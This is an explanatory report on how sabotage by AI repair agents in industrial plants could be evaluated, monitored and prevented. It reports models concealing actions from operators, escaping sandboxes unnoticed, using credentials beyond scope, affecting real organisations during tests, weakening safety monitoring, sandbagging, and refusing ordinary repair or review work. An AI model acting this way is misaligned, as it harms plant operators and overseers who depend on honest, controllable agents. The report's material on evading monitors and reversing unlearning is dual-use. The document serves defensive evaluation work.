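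In Booz Allen's laboratory, too, one model identified a way to conceal its actions. It could send real commands to the controllers and at the same time "make the operator screens lie", as Pogorelec quotes it. But in that test the model took over the control room's displays full-screen, which no operator could have missed.

Researchers testing whether a repair agent could commit subtle sabotage would have to give it a genuine fault to fix, along with the documents, telemetry and permissions that a plant would normally provide. Engineers would then have to investigate, because the agent's success would depend on whether they blamed a fault, a poor repair or the agent itself. This information and access would make the task easier than existing tests, since the agent would not have to find the controller or guess what its values meant, but the investigation would make it harder. In those tests,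 GPT 5.5 could nearly always force a simple process into a harmful state once it had found the right value, but it never had to leave behind a convincing innocent explanation.

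## What sabotage evaluations measure

A sabotage evaluation tests whether an AI system could, or would, secretly work against the people it is supposed to serve. An infrastructure operator would need to know this about a repair agent, but none of the industrial attack tests required an agent to hide what it was doing. AI developers and outside evaluators do run sabotage evaluations, though the published ones mainly concern AI companies' own code and research.

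### Attempts, successes and detection

A model causes harm only if it attempts something harmful and the attempt succeeds. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) uses this to divide the risk from Claude Mythos Preview into two parts, which the company assessed separately. Subtle sabotage also has to go unrecognised, so the probability that a repair job ends in hidden sabotage is

P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt) × P(nobody notices, given success).

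Propensity is the chance that a model attempts sabotage. The model's chance of success depends on its capability and on the protections around it. The chance that anyone notices depends on how well the model hides its actions and how well its overseers look for them.

Evaluators rarely measure the whole product at once. They usually design a test around one question:

| Question | What evaluators have the model do | What they count |
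|---|---|---|
| Can it do covert harm? (capability) | Pursue a harmful goal while a monitor watches | Attempts that succeed without an alert |
| Does it tend to? (propensity) | Do an ordinary task that offers a chance to misbehave | Scenarios in which it misbehaves |
| Would overseers notice? (detection) | Produce harmful attempts and honest work for a monitor to judge | Attempts the monitor misses and honest work it flags |

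A good result on one question can't make up for not knowing the answer to another. For example, a low propensity for sabotage offers little protection if an outsider takes control of the agent.

### Whether a model can do covert harm

To measure sabotage capability, evaluators tell the model to do something harmful without alerting a monitor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 includes several such tests. In one, SHADE-Arena, an agent must complete an ordinary task and a harmful one alongside it. Others test individual skills that covert harm might require, such as keeping a password secret or deliberately doing something only very rarely.

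The UK institute AISI has tested whether models can escape a sandbox, an environment that limits what a model can reach, without triggering an alert. The monitor had access to the model's actions but not its written reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of its attempts, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Earlier models had succeeded in less than 15%. The monitor detected nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

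The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused. Across all runs, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% (0.36 × 0.45). The higher figure better indicates what the model can do, and so the danger if somebody finds a way around its refusals. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so neither figure describes the product that customers use.

Capability scores can be too low if the model doesn't do its best. Evaluators call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and Anthropic assesses that risk separately. The scores can also lead an infrastructure operator to overestimate a model's ability to cause harm. A model succeeds at escaping a sandbox as soon as it gets out, but the agents in PLCBench often upset a process and then failed to keep it in a harmful state.

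### Whether a model tends to misbehave

Propensity tests give the model a normal task and an opportunity to break the rules. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Mythos 5.2 as a version of the general-purpose model Claude Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards for approved organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research. Before releasing Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic put it in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often it used credentials or files from outside the permitted area. Help Net Security reported that it did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for another recent model, Claude Opus 5.5.

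Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, although he thinks the company bases its risk ratings more on overall impressions than on fixed criteria.

The improvement over Mythos 5 is large, but the sandbox test does not measure sabotage directly. An agent that uses a password nobody gave it may only be trying to finish its task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar behaviour outside this test, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction to reach data, with minimal real-world impact. A repair agent that behaved this way might use an engineer's login without permission to fix a pump, which would be dangerous even though the agent was not trying to damage anything.

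A test that counts only boundary violations could also miss a saboteur. An operator gives a repair agent permission to change equipment, so the agent could do damage without using any off-limits file or credential, and it would then score 0%.

Anthropic's and AISI's results illustrate why propensity and capability need separate tests. In Anthropic's result, Mythos 5.2 seldom crossed a boundary during ordinary tasks. When AISI asked it to escape and it agreed, it escaped unnoticed about three times as often as earlier models. The two percentages are not directly comparable because the sandboxes were different, but the model seems to have become less inclined to break out and better at doing so.

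### How many trials a low rate requires

Suppose an evaluator gives an agent 300 independent repair jobs and finds no harmful act. If the agent does something harmful in a fraction p of jobs, the probability of a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

A clean record over 300 jobs is good evidence against a harm rate above about 1%, but it can't rule out a lower one. An agent that sabotages one job in a thousand would pass all 300 with a probability of 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. The upper bound on the harm rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials.

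One percent is a high rate for a widely used agent. It would amount to 350 of the 35,000 incidents that Microsoft's own Azure agents have mitigated. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, an evaluator would need about 30,000 clean jobs.

Comparing two agents takes more trials still. Suppose one harms the system in 5% of jobs and the other in 10%, and an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) while accepting a 5% risk of reporting a difference where none exists (5% two-sided significance). The standard approximation for the number of trials per agent is

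n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90] / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the chosen significance level and power. Each agent in SREGym made 270 repair attempts, and a test of that size would often miss an increase in the harm rate from 5% to 10%.

By the same formula, a couple of dozen scenarios per model would be enough to tell 3.1% from 39% in Anthropic's results. Telling 3.1% from 3.3% would take roughly 120,000 per model, so there is no good reason to think Mythos 5.2 behaves better than Opus 5.5 in this respect.

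Both calculations assume the trials are independent, and repeated runs of the same scenario usually aren't. An agent that behaves well in 300 attempts at one database fault might behave differently with a cooling fault. Evaluators can use more scenarios, but then they have fewer runs of each. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, describes an audit with 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios. The coverage is broad, but each scenario gets only two sessions on average. Two clean sessions give an upper bound of 78% for a single scenario.

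The calculations also assume that the evaluator recognises every harmful act. If the evaluator misses half of them, the upper bound after 300 apparently clean jobs doubles to about 2%. When sabotage is made to look like a fault, the number of missed acts may be unknown, and the bound is then of very little use.

### When the model suspects a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than its other recent models, and acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. In 96% of cases in one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

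Suppose a model misbehaves at rate a when it suspects a test and at rate b when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of trials, the evaluator will measure an average rate of

0.96a + 0.04b.

In an extreme case, a model might never misbehave when it suspects a test but do so half the time otherwise. If it suspected a test in 96% of trials, the evaluator would measure a misbehavior rate of only 2%. If an evaluator instead ran 300 trials and saw no misbehavior, the model would have been unsuspecting in only about 12 of them. Those 12 alone would give an upper bound of 22% on the misbehavior rate, compared with 1% from all 300.

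A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is, and a model that does believe it may not change its behaviour. Counting how often models mention a test can also miss suspicion that they do not write down. In the June system card, Anthropic reported significant rates of test awareness in Mythos 5 that the model did not always put into words. The company therefore also looked for signs of this awareness in the model's internal activity, suppressed them and checked whether the model behaved differently.

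During a cybersecurity test by AISI, Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it had access to the real internet. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions beyond the test's scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or greater awareness of being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). This matters to buyers of repair agents because an improvement that comes from recognising tests may disappear in a real plant.

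An agent can also do harm by mistaking a real system for a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests. Evaluators had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A repair agent that mistook a working plant for a simulation might be similarly careless.

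This problem affects capability tests less because the evaluator openly asks for the harmful behaviour. A model that suspects it is being tested might still refuse or deliberately underperform, but it has less reason to pretend it would never attempt the behaviour.

### Whether overseers would notice

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. Another AI model often does the monitoring, reviewing the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. Evaluators test this monitor by showing it records of known harmful attempts and measuring its miss rate, the share it fails to flag.

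The result of a sabotage evaluation depends heavily on which attempts the evaluators choose. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, found that a monitor OpenAI formerly used missed between 0.5% and 23.0% of harmful attempts, depending on how the researchers prepared them. An operator who saw only the 0.5% figure might trust the monitor far too much.

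A miss rate also doesn't measure how much honest work a monitor flags. A monitor that flagged every repair would never miss sabotage. Suppose 10 of 10,000 repair jobs are sabotage, and a monitor catches 8 of them but also flags 5% of the honest jobs. The operator would have to investigate about 508 alerts to find those 8. A repair agent might cause more false alarms than other agents, because an honest repair that goes wrong can look a lot like sabotage.

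Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. One is the need to reason in writing, which matters because a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can only find plans the agent wrote down. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

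When current models misbehave, they still leave plenty of evidence. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) cites several recent incidents that people could investigate because the models' reasoning and the system logs recorded so much of what happened. Rein, who works at the evaluation organisation METR, warns that these records help only if the agent can't interfere with them, and argues that companies should protect them as carefully as other security-critical systems. In October 2026, ABC News reported two cases in which OpenAI's agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

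A repair agent may have legitimate reasons to change logging or adjust alarms, so an operator could struggle to tell maintenance of the monitoring equipment from interference with it.

Even good records help only investigators who know what to look for. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for unauthorised access and found three incidents, but it missed a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search left out. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, using signs of internet access such as web addresses to select 9.2 million for Claude to review more closely, and found nothing else as serious. Subtle sabotage of a plant would have no such obvious sign, because the harmful command could be one the agent sends every week.

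AISI treats its counts of models cheating on tests as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cases. An operator's count of sabotage by a repair agent would be a lower bound for the same reason.

### Why METR trusted limited capability more than safeguards

Developers now combine these kinds of evidence into formal risk reports. Anthropic's first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), rated the risk from the company's models "very low, but not fully negligible". By September 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

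Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its argument with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to oversee them. Much of the remaining argument depends on this claim, because if models could hide serious misbehaviour, the fact that nobody has seen any would be much weaker evidence that it isn't happening.

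METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to alignment training or safeguards. They considered Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

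METR was unwilling to rely on a low chance of an attempt or a high chance of detection, so it judged the risk to be low mainly because an attempt was unlikely to succeed. That reason is the least durable of the three, because developers are constantly trying to make their models more capable.

METR describes its review as relatively lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made small changes after Anthropic commented but kept their conclusions. Their judgment is therefore more independent than Anthropic's own, but they did not investigate the models separately.

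METR's reassurance also does not easily apply to a repair agent. The harms in Anthropic's report are catastrophes, caused by, for example, corrupting safety research or the training of later models. A model might be far from able to cause a catastrophe and still be able to ruin a compressor or quietly wear out a water company's pumps. In PLCBench, an older model could already force simple simulated processes into harmful states.

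The timing of detection matters too. Anthropic argues that a misbehaving model would probably make several attempts, and that its monitoring would probably catch at least one before the harm became catastrophic. If a monitor missed 20% of attempts, and the attempts were independent, it would miss three in a row only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). Catching a later attempt may still leave an AI company time to undo the damage, but in a plant the first attempt might already have destroyed equipment.

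### Repair and covert harm on the same system

No published evaluation appears to score both an agent's repairs and its covert harm on the same infrastructure. Griffin and colleagues come closest, pairing a main task that a user has requested with a harmful side task in the same environment. Faisal (2026), in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*, reports that their study used 30 infrastructure-as-code tasks, which involve writing the files that define a company's cloud systems. A repair agent does similar work, since the same files often need changing after an outage. But the tasks were routine jobs, and the study measured how well a monitor caught the harmful side tasks, not how well the agent could restore a failing service.

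Repair tests, by contrast, contain real faults and check whether the service recovers. Incident-Arena's safety gate also detects changes that the task did not allow. But the agents in these tests are not told to do covert harm, and the checks measure only the state of the system, not why the agent changed it, so an agent that failed the gate by accident would get the same score as one that failed it on purpose.

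Combining scores from separate tests would not fill this gap. A model might rank high on both repairs and covert harm because it is more capable overall, so a correlation between the two would not show that repair skill transfers to sabotage. Comparing a model before and after training on repair work would give more direct evidence of whether that training makes it better at sabotage, but none of these tests does this.

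The effect of real faults on detection is also unknown. Evaluators usually test whether a monitor can pick out a harmful attempt from ordinary work. During an outage, alarms are already sounding and engineers expect the agent to make unusual changes quickly, so sabotage might be easier to miss. But people also watch a failing service more closely, and they may notice things they would otherwise overlook.

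Most monitor tests also end when the monitor flags or clears the agent's record, before a maintenance engineer would open the broken equipment.

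## Withholding dangerous knowledge from a repair agent

A monitor would have less to catch if the agent did not know how to sabotage a plant or refused to do it. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, remove dangerous knowledge from it, or offer their strongest models only to customers they have checked. Each of these measures could also make the agent worse at repairs.

### Refusals in the middle of a repair

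Developers train models to decline dangerous requests and run separate programs, called classifiers, that flag them. When a classifier flags a request to Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's own apps pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. A repair agent that triggered the classifier might therefore have to continue with a weaker model during an outage.

The models' safeguards sometimes blocked even the ordinary repairs in Incident-Arena. Fu and colleagues allowed three retries after a refusal, but none after an agent ran out of time or made a bad repair. Retrying usually worked, and they recorded a failure if the model still refused.

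Counting a persistent refusal as a failure makes sense in a test of usefulness, because the service stays broken. But a refusal does no further damage, unlike some of the repairs in SRE-Marathon. Under the retry rule, a model that refuses once and then completes the repair counts as a success, even though users in a real outage would have waited through the refusal. That kind of refusal also wouldn't stop a saboteur who was willing to ask again.

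Refusals can also interfere with oversight. When Fu and colleagues asked four models to search the 3,000 trial records for cheating, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to review 696 of them, nearly a quarter. Opus 5 refused 138, GPT-6 Astra refused 11, and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused none. The instruction to look for exploits may have triggered the safeguards more than the repairs described in the records did. Still, an operator who used such a model to monitor a repair agent could get no verdict on many of the agent's jobs.

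Developers can loosen the safeguards, and Anthropic has done so. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it acknowledged that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and sometimes blocked harmless requests, as CyberScoop reported. A month later, Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Opus 5's classifiers let the model look for weaknesses in source code but block it from writing exploits, the programs that attack those weaknesses.

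An exploit is fairly easy to recognise, but sabotaging a plant may take only ordinary commands. Refusals are more likely to stop an outsider who openly asks how to wreck a compressor than to stop sabotage of this kind.

### Whether patching and exploiting improve together

Training a model only on repair may not prevent it from learning how to sabotage. The closest evidence comes from software security, where patching a flaw and exploiting it both require understanding it.

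In April 2026 Anthropic said the improvements that made Claude Mythos Preview much better at patching vulnerabilities also made it much better at exploiting them. The company had not explicitly trained the model to write exploits and described the skill as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". In a test with about 7,000 entry points into open-source software, two earlier Claude models each reached the third of five severity levels only once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of the program's execution, on ten fully patched targets.

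Those figures measure only exploitation, so they don't show how closely the two skills rose together. They are also one company's account of its own models. But Anthropic had a similar experience with Opus 5, which improved substantially at cybersecurity tasks as it became more capable in general, even though Anthropic had avoided training it on them.

Opus 5 also provides some evidence that a model can be good at diagnosing a weakness without being equally good at exploiting it. It finds vulnerabilities about as well as Mythos 5 but is far behind at exploiting them. The two models differ in other ways, so the gap may not come from the decision to leave out cybersecurity training. Anthropic had tried a more direct approach with Opus 4.7, experimenting during training with ways to selectively reduce its cyber capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7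 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*.

Repairs can also help attackers who did not find the flaw themselves. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview could turn a newly disclosed vulnerability into a working exploit in hours instead of weeks. Plants are especially exposed because they often have to wait for a planned outage to install a patch.

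### How developers remove knowledge

Data filtering removes documents on a dangerous subject before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter searched each document for terms from a blocklist, such as "pathogen". If it found at least two, it either discarded the document or passed it to a classifier that judged the content. The strictest version removed about 8% of the documents. Models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on the filtered data did much worse on questions about the dangerous material and no worse on unrelated subjects.

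Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses normal training by making the model worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject. Another common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal response to such text towards a random pattern while trying to preserve its response to other text.

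A subject with both good and harmful uses is hard to remove cleanly. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that harmful and harmless tasks share vocabulary and reasoning, so changes meant for one also affect the other. Filtering can have a similar problem. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so discarding whole documents can remove too much good material. The alternative is to hide only the unwanted words.

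### What removal costs and how long it lasts

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) treated medicine as the unwanted subject and biology as the neighbouring one. They measured how much removing medicine damaged biology and how much effort it took to undo the removal. Their own method filters out medical documents and, at intervals throughout training, applies gradient ascent on some of the documents the filter removed.

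The table shows the results for their largest models, with about a billion parameters. Loss measures how little probability a model gives to the correct answer, so a larger increase means the model has lost more knowledge. The increases are relative to a model trained on everything. The last column shows how much medical text an attacker had to train the model on before it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. A token is a word or part of a word.

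| Method | Increase in loss, medicine | Increase in loss, biology | Medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering individual tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million tokens |

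Every method damaged knowledge of biology. With document filtering, the damage was about a third of that to medical knowledge (0.44 / 1.27 ≈ 0.35). With suppression during training, it was about a seventh (0.59 / 4.09 ≈ 0.14). The damage to general knowledge was much smaller, with increases of 0.03 to 0.16. The new method was less selective in the smallest models, where it damaged knowledge of biology more than any other method did.

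Suppressing the knowledge during training also made it about 20 times harder to restore than filtering alone did. But restoring it still took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion on which Glarou and Jaggi trained the model, so anyone who could retrain the model could probably reverse the removal.

These results seem to conflict with those of O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models resisted training on about 300 million tokens of the removed material. But O'Brien's team asked questions about dangerous biology, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical text, which it may learn to do partly by picking up the style. The studies also differed in the size of their models and the breadth of the subjects they removed. Both teams agree that unlearning after training is easier to reverse than filtering. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026),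 a survey, reports that such unlearning methods mostly hide knowledge rather than remove it, and describes a model treated with RMU that recovered most of its hazardous abilities after training on as few as ten unrelated examples.

None of these experiments involved knowledge of industrial plants, and no published study appears to have tried to remove it. The standard test of dangerous knowledge, which *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) uses, has 3,668 questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, but no category for industrial operations.

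Industrial knowledge would probably be harder to remove selectively than medical knowledge. A blocklist can filter out documents that contain the word "pathogen", but a document that explains how a pump overheats is likely to be the pump's maintenance manual, which a repair agent needs. Removing a whole ability can be easier than separating its good and bad uses. *Reveal and Release* (2025) reports removing almost all of a model's coding ability while preserving its skill at mathematics, but a cloud repair agent needs to code.

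*OBLIVION* (2026) comes closest to a repair agent's situation. It examines whether an agent can rebuild an operational skill that its operator has withdrawn. Parts of the skill may survive in helper programs, saved memories and records of earlier tasks, so changing the model alone may not remove it. Microsoft's Azure agent has a memory of this kind.

### When the operator supplies the documents

A model can also use knowledge it never learned in training if the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. They designed the questions to be hard for a non-expert to answer alone but trivial with the summary. The filtered models did well when they received the summary.

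A repair agent works under similar conditions, because it has the plant's documents. Filtering might keep it from recalling the temperature at which a pump fails, but it could find the figure in the pump's manual. The experiment tested reading comprehension in biology, so it doesn't show how well an agent could use a plant's documents to plan sabotage. A manual also doesn't explain every consequence of a change, and an agent with less engineering knowledge might miss some.

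One defence, circuit breaking, did stop the models from using the supplied text. It is applied after training and disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. In a repair agent, it might also stop the agent from using the pump manual to fix the pump. Circuit breaking also quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on ordinary encyclopedia articles. Companies often train models on their own internal documents, so an operator could accidentally undo this protection.

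An agent can learn facts from telemetry that no document contains, as the agents in PLCBench did. Removing an agent's knowledge of pumps would not remove its ability to learn by experiment, which it also needs to diagnose unfamiliar faults.

### Offering the strongest models only to vetted users

Restricting access leaves the model's knowledge intact and limits who can use it. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of the same model, and released the less restricted Mythos 5 only to a few trusted partners.

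Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview mainly to large technology and finance companies, which used it to find and fix flaws in their software under a programme called Project Glasswing. Operational technology suppliers and their industry groups objected that Anthropic had left out a widely exposed part of critical infrastructure that hackers often attack. Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* relies on four anonymous people familiar with the discussions. One said the people who chose the first partners "weren't thinking in those terms", though that did not mean nobody was considering the industry's needs. Some firms were already in the process of getting access by then.

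The objection is reasonable, but it is hard to say how much harm the delay did. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official, told Nextgov/FCW that firms with access still have to decide which flaws to fix first. Plants also depend on suppliers for many patches. An earlier list of flaws would have helped most where someone could act on it.

Access has since widened. Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing in June 2026, according to CX Today's *Nozomi Networks Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, and Nozomi Networks, which sells OT security products, joined the following month. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to a programme that includes subsidised access for water systems and electricity providers, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). In October Anthropic enlisted eleven companies, including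 CrowdStrike and Hitachi, to help defend power and water systems (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*). These programmes are for cybersecurity and do not authorise a model to operate a plant.

The rules for vetted users could still affect companies that build repair agents. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access, each with stricter security requirements than the last. Unvetted users can still use general models to patch known problems and sort security alerts. An approved company may use the less restricted models on its own systems and can apply to have its staff use them on a customer's. As of October, though, it could not sell a product that gave customers access to such a model. A supplier that wanted to sell water companies a repair agent built on one would have to wait or use a general model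 instead.

Another drawback, described in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), is that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. Anthropic reviews an application within about seven business days, which is too slow for a utility that discovers during an outage that it needs access. The company may also turn away organisations whose identity it cannot confirm or whose main work is not defensive.

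Vetting customers doesn't make the model safer. An approved utility's agent could still harm the plant if it had harmful aims or if an intruder took over the utility's account. Anthropic requires stronger logins and usually keeps records of use to look for misuse, but these measures help mainly against a stolen account.

### Which attackers withholding would slow

The best argument for withholding dangerous knowledge is that it may hinder outsiders with little skill. Anthropic warns that more capable models could enable more attackers to target critical infrastructure. ZionSiphon's developers, for example, might have got further with a model that knew more about desalination. If withholding knowledge delays people like them, plant operators gain time to fix weaknesses.

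The length of that delay depends on what else the attackers can use. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model with a search tool adds little when a person could find the same information directly, and much of the engineering behind pumps and refrigeration is in textbooks. Attackers can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In 2025 O'Brien's team cited estimates that these models were six to twelve months behind the best closed ones. Refusals and vetting offer little protection once someone can retrain a model, so filtering before training is most valuable for open-weight models.

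Withholding knowledge offers much less protection against an agent already working in a plant. Its operator has already passed any required vetting, wants it to accept repair requests, and has given it the site's documents and readings. Removing enough knowledge to make the agent harmless would probably leave it unable to do its job, although nobody has tested this on industrial equipment.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a compromise for models that stay on a company's own servers. The developer could filter sensitive knowledge out of the model, keep it in a separate database and give the model access only when it is working for trusted users. A member of the public would get a model with little information about how to make a compressor fail, while a refrigeration engineer's repair agent could look it up, as could an intruder who took over that agent.

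## Letting the agent diagnose without controlling the plant

An operator who can't remove dangerous engineering knowledge from a repair agent can still keep the agent away from the controls. The agent reads telemetry, works out what is wrong and tells a person how to fix it, but it has no connection for sending commands. It can damage equipment only if somebody follows its advice.

### From a sensor reading to a human decision

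If the owner of a cold store wants an agent to monitor its refrigeration plant, the first step is to copy the plant's readings to a network outside the control network. In a push-based design, a computer inside the control network starts every data transfer, so no outside system has to log in to request it. A firewall can enforce this rule, but someone might misconfigure it. A data diode enforces it in hardware. It typically has a light transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other, so no signal can travel back.

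The agent then analyses the copied data on the company's business network or in the cloud. It might notice that a compressor is using more power while the room it cools is getting warmer, compare this with the maintenance records, and conclude that a valve is sticking. It writes a recommendation that names the valve, gives the evidence and proposes a repair. A refrigeration engineer reads the recommendation, inspects the valve, decides what to do and makes any change.

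This design works the same way whether an intruder has taken over the agent or the agent itself has harmful aims, because the agent can't send commands to the valve in either case. Unlike a refusal, it doesn't depend on how the model behaves. The drawback is that the agent can only observe, so a person has to step in if it needs to test an explanation by making a small change or get more frequent readings from a sensor.

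A data diode also doesn't stop people from carrying the agent's work back into the plant. If the agent drafts a new control program and an engineer loads it onto the PLC, the plant will follow the agent's instructions, possibly for years. In the other direction, an intruder already inside the control network could send altered readings out through the diode, and the agent would then recommend a repair for a fault that doesn't exist.

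### What the agencies advise

Official advice on these designs came in December 2025 with CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA wrote it with Australia's cyber security agency and seven partners, including the NSA and the British, Canadian and German agencies. The advice is voluntary and has four principles:

| Principle | What it means for a plant that wants a repair agent |
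|---|---|
| Understand AI | Learn how models fail, and train staff to check the output and keep their manual skills |
| Consider AI use in the OT domain | Ask whether a simpler tool would do, protect the plant's data, and find out what vendors have built into their products |
| Establish AI governance and assurance frameworks | Decide who is responsible for what, carry out audits, and test the system away from live equipment first |
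| Embed oversight and failsafe practices | Log what the AI does, keep people involved in decisions, and plan for the AI to fail |

The agencies favour designs in which the plant sends out the readings or summaries the AI needs, directly or through an intermediary. This keeps the AI system from becoming a permanent route into the plant. Sending only summaries also limits what a thief could learn. The agencies warn that a central store of operational data could help someone plan a more precise attack, and that network and logic diagrams stay useful to attackers for a long time. More detailed telemetry also seemed to help the weaker models in PLCBench cause harm. But a summary can omit evidence needed for a diagnosis. For example, an hourly average would hide a pressure spike that lasted a few seconds.

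The agencies begin their advice on oversight with "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning the physical safety of people and property. They want engineers and operators to take part in decisions about critical actions, and suggest putting an advisory system's recommendations through the plant's existing process for approving changes. They are more cautious about AI that influences control directly, because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". They advise operators to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop", but don't propose a ban.

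CISA and its partners are firmer about language models, writing that these "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT because they can produce plausible but false information. A repair agent could still give advice under this rule, but it is hard to say which decisions in a plant concern safety. For example, if an agent doing ordinary diagnosis concludes that a pressure sensor is faulty, and a technician then ignores that sensor's alarm, the agent has in effect made a safety decision.

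The agencies tell operators to set thresholds at which a process returns to conventional automation or manual control, and to plan how staff would bypass or replace the AI. This is easy with an advisory agent because the PLCs are already running the plant.

### Treating the agent as a remote contractor

CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the FBI and the US departments of War, Energy and State, covers access to plants more generally. Under zero trust, an operator assumes that an intruder has already got in, and so checks each request for access, even from inside the network. Much of the advice concerns people who connect remotely, such as a supplier's technicians, but an operator could also apply it to a repair agent.

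The agencies strongly recommend that remote users enter through a jump host, a single well-protected computer that can record what they do. Operators often let suppliers connect only during agreed maintenance periods. They may intend a connection for monitoring only, but CISA and its partners point out that operators can't enforce this without controlling which accounts can make changes. Likewise, an agent instructed only to read data can still make changes if its account can write to a controller.

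The agencies want engineering, safety, operations and maintenance reviews, and then formal management approval, before anyone changes a plant. They acknowledge that this is almost always slower than changing ordinary IT systems. An agent might write its recommendation in seconds, but the reviews might take days.

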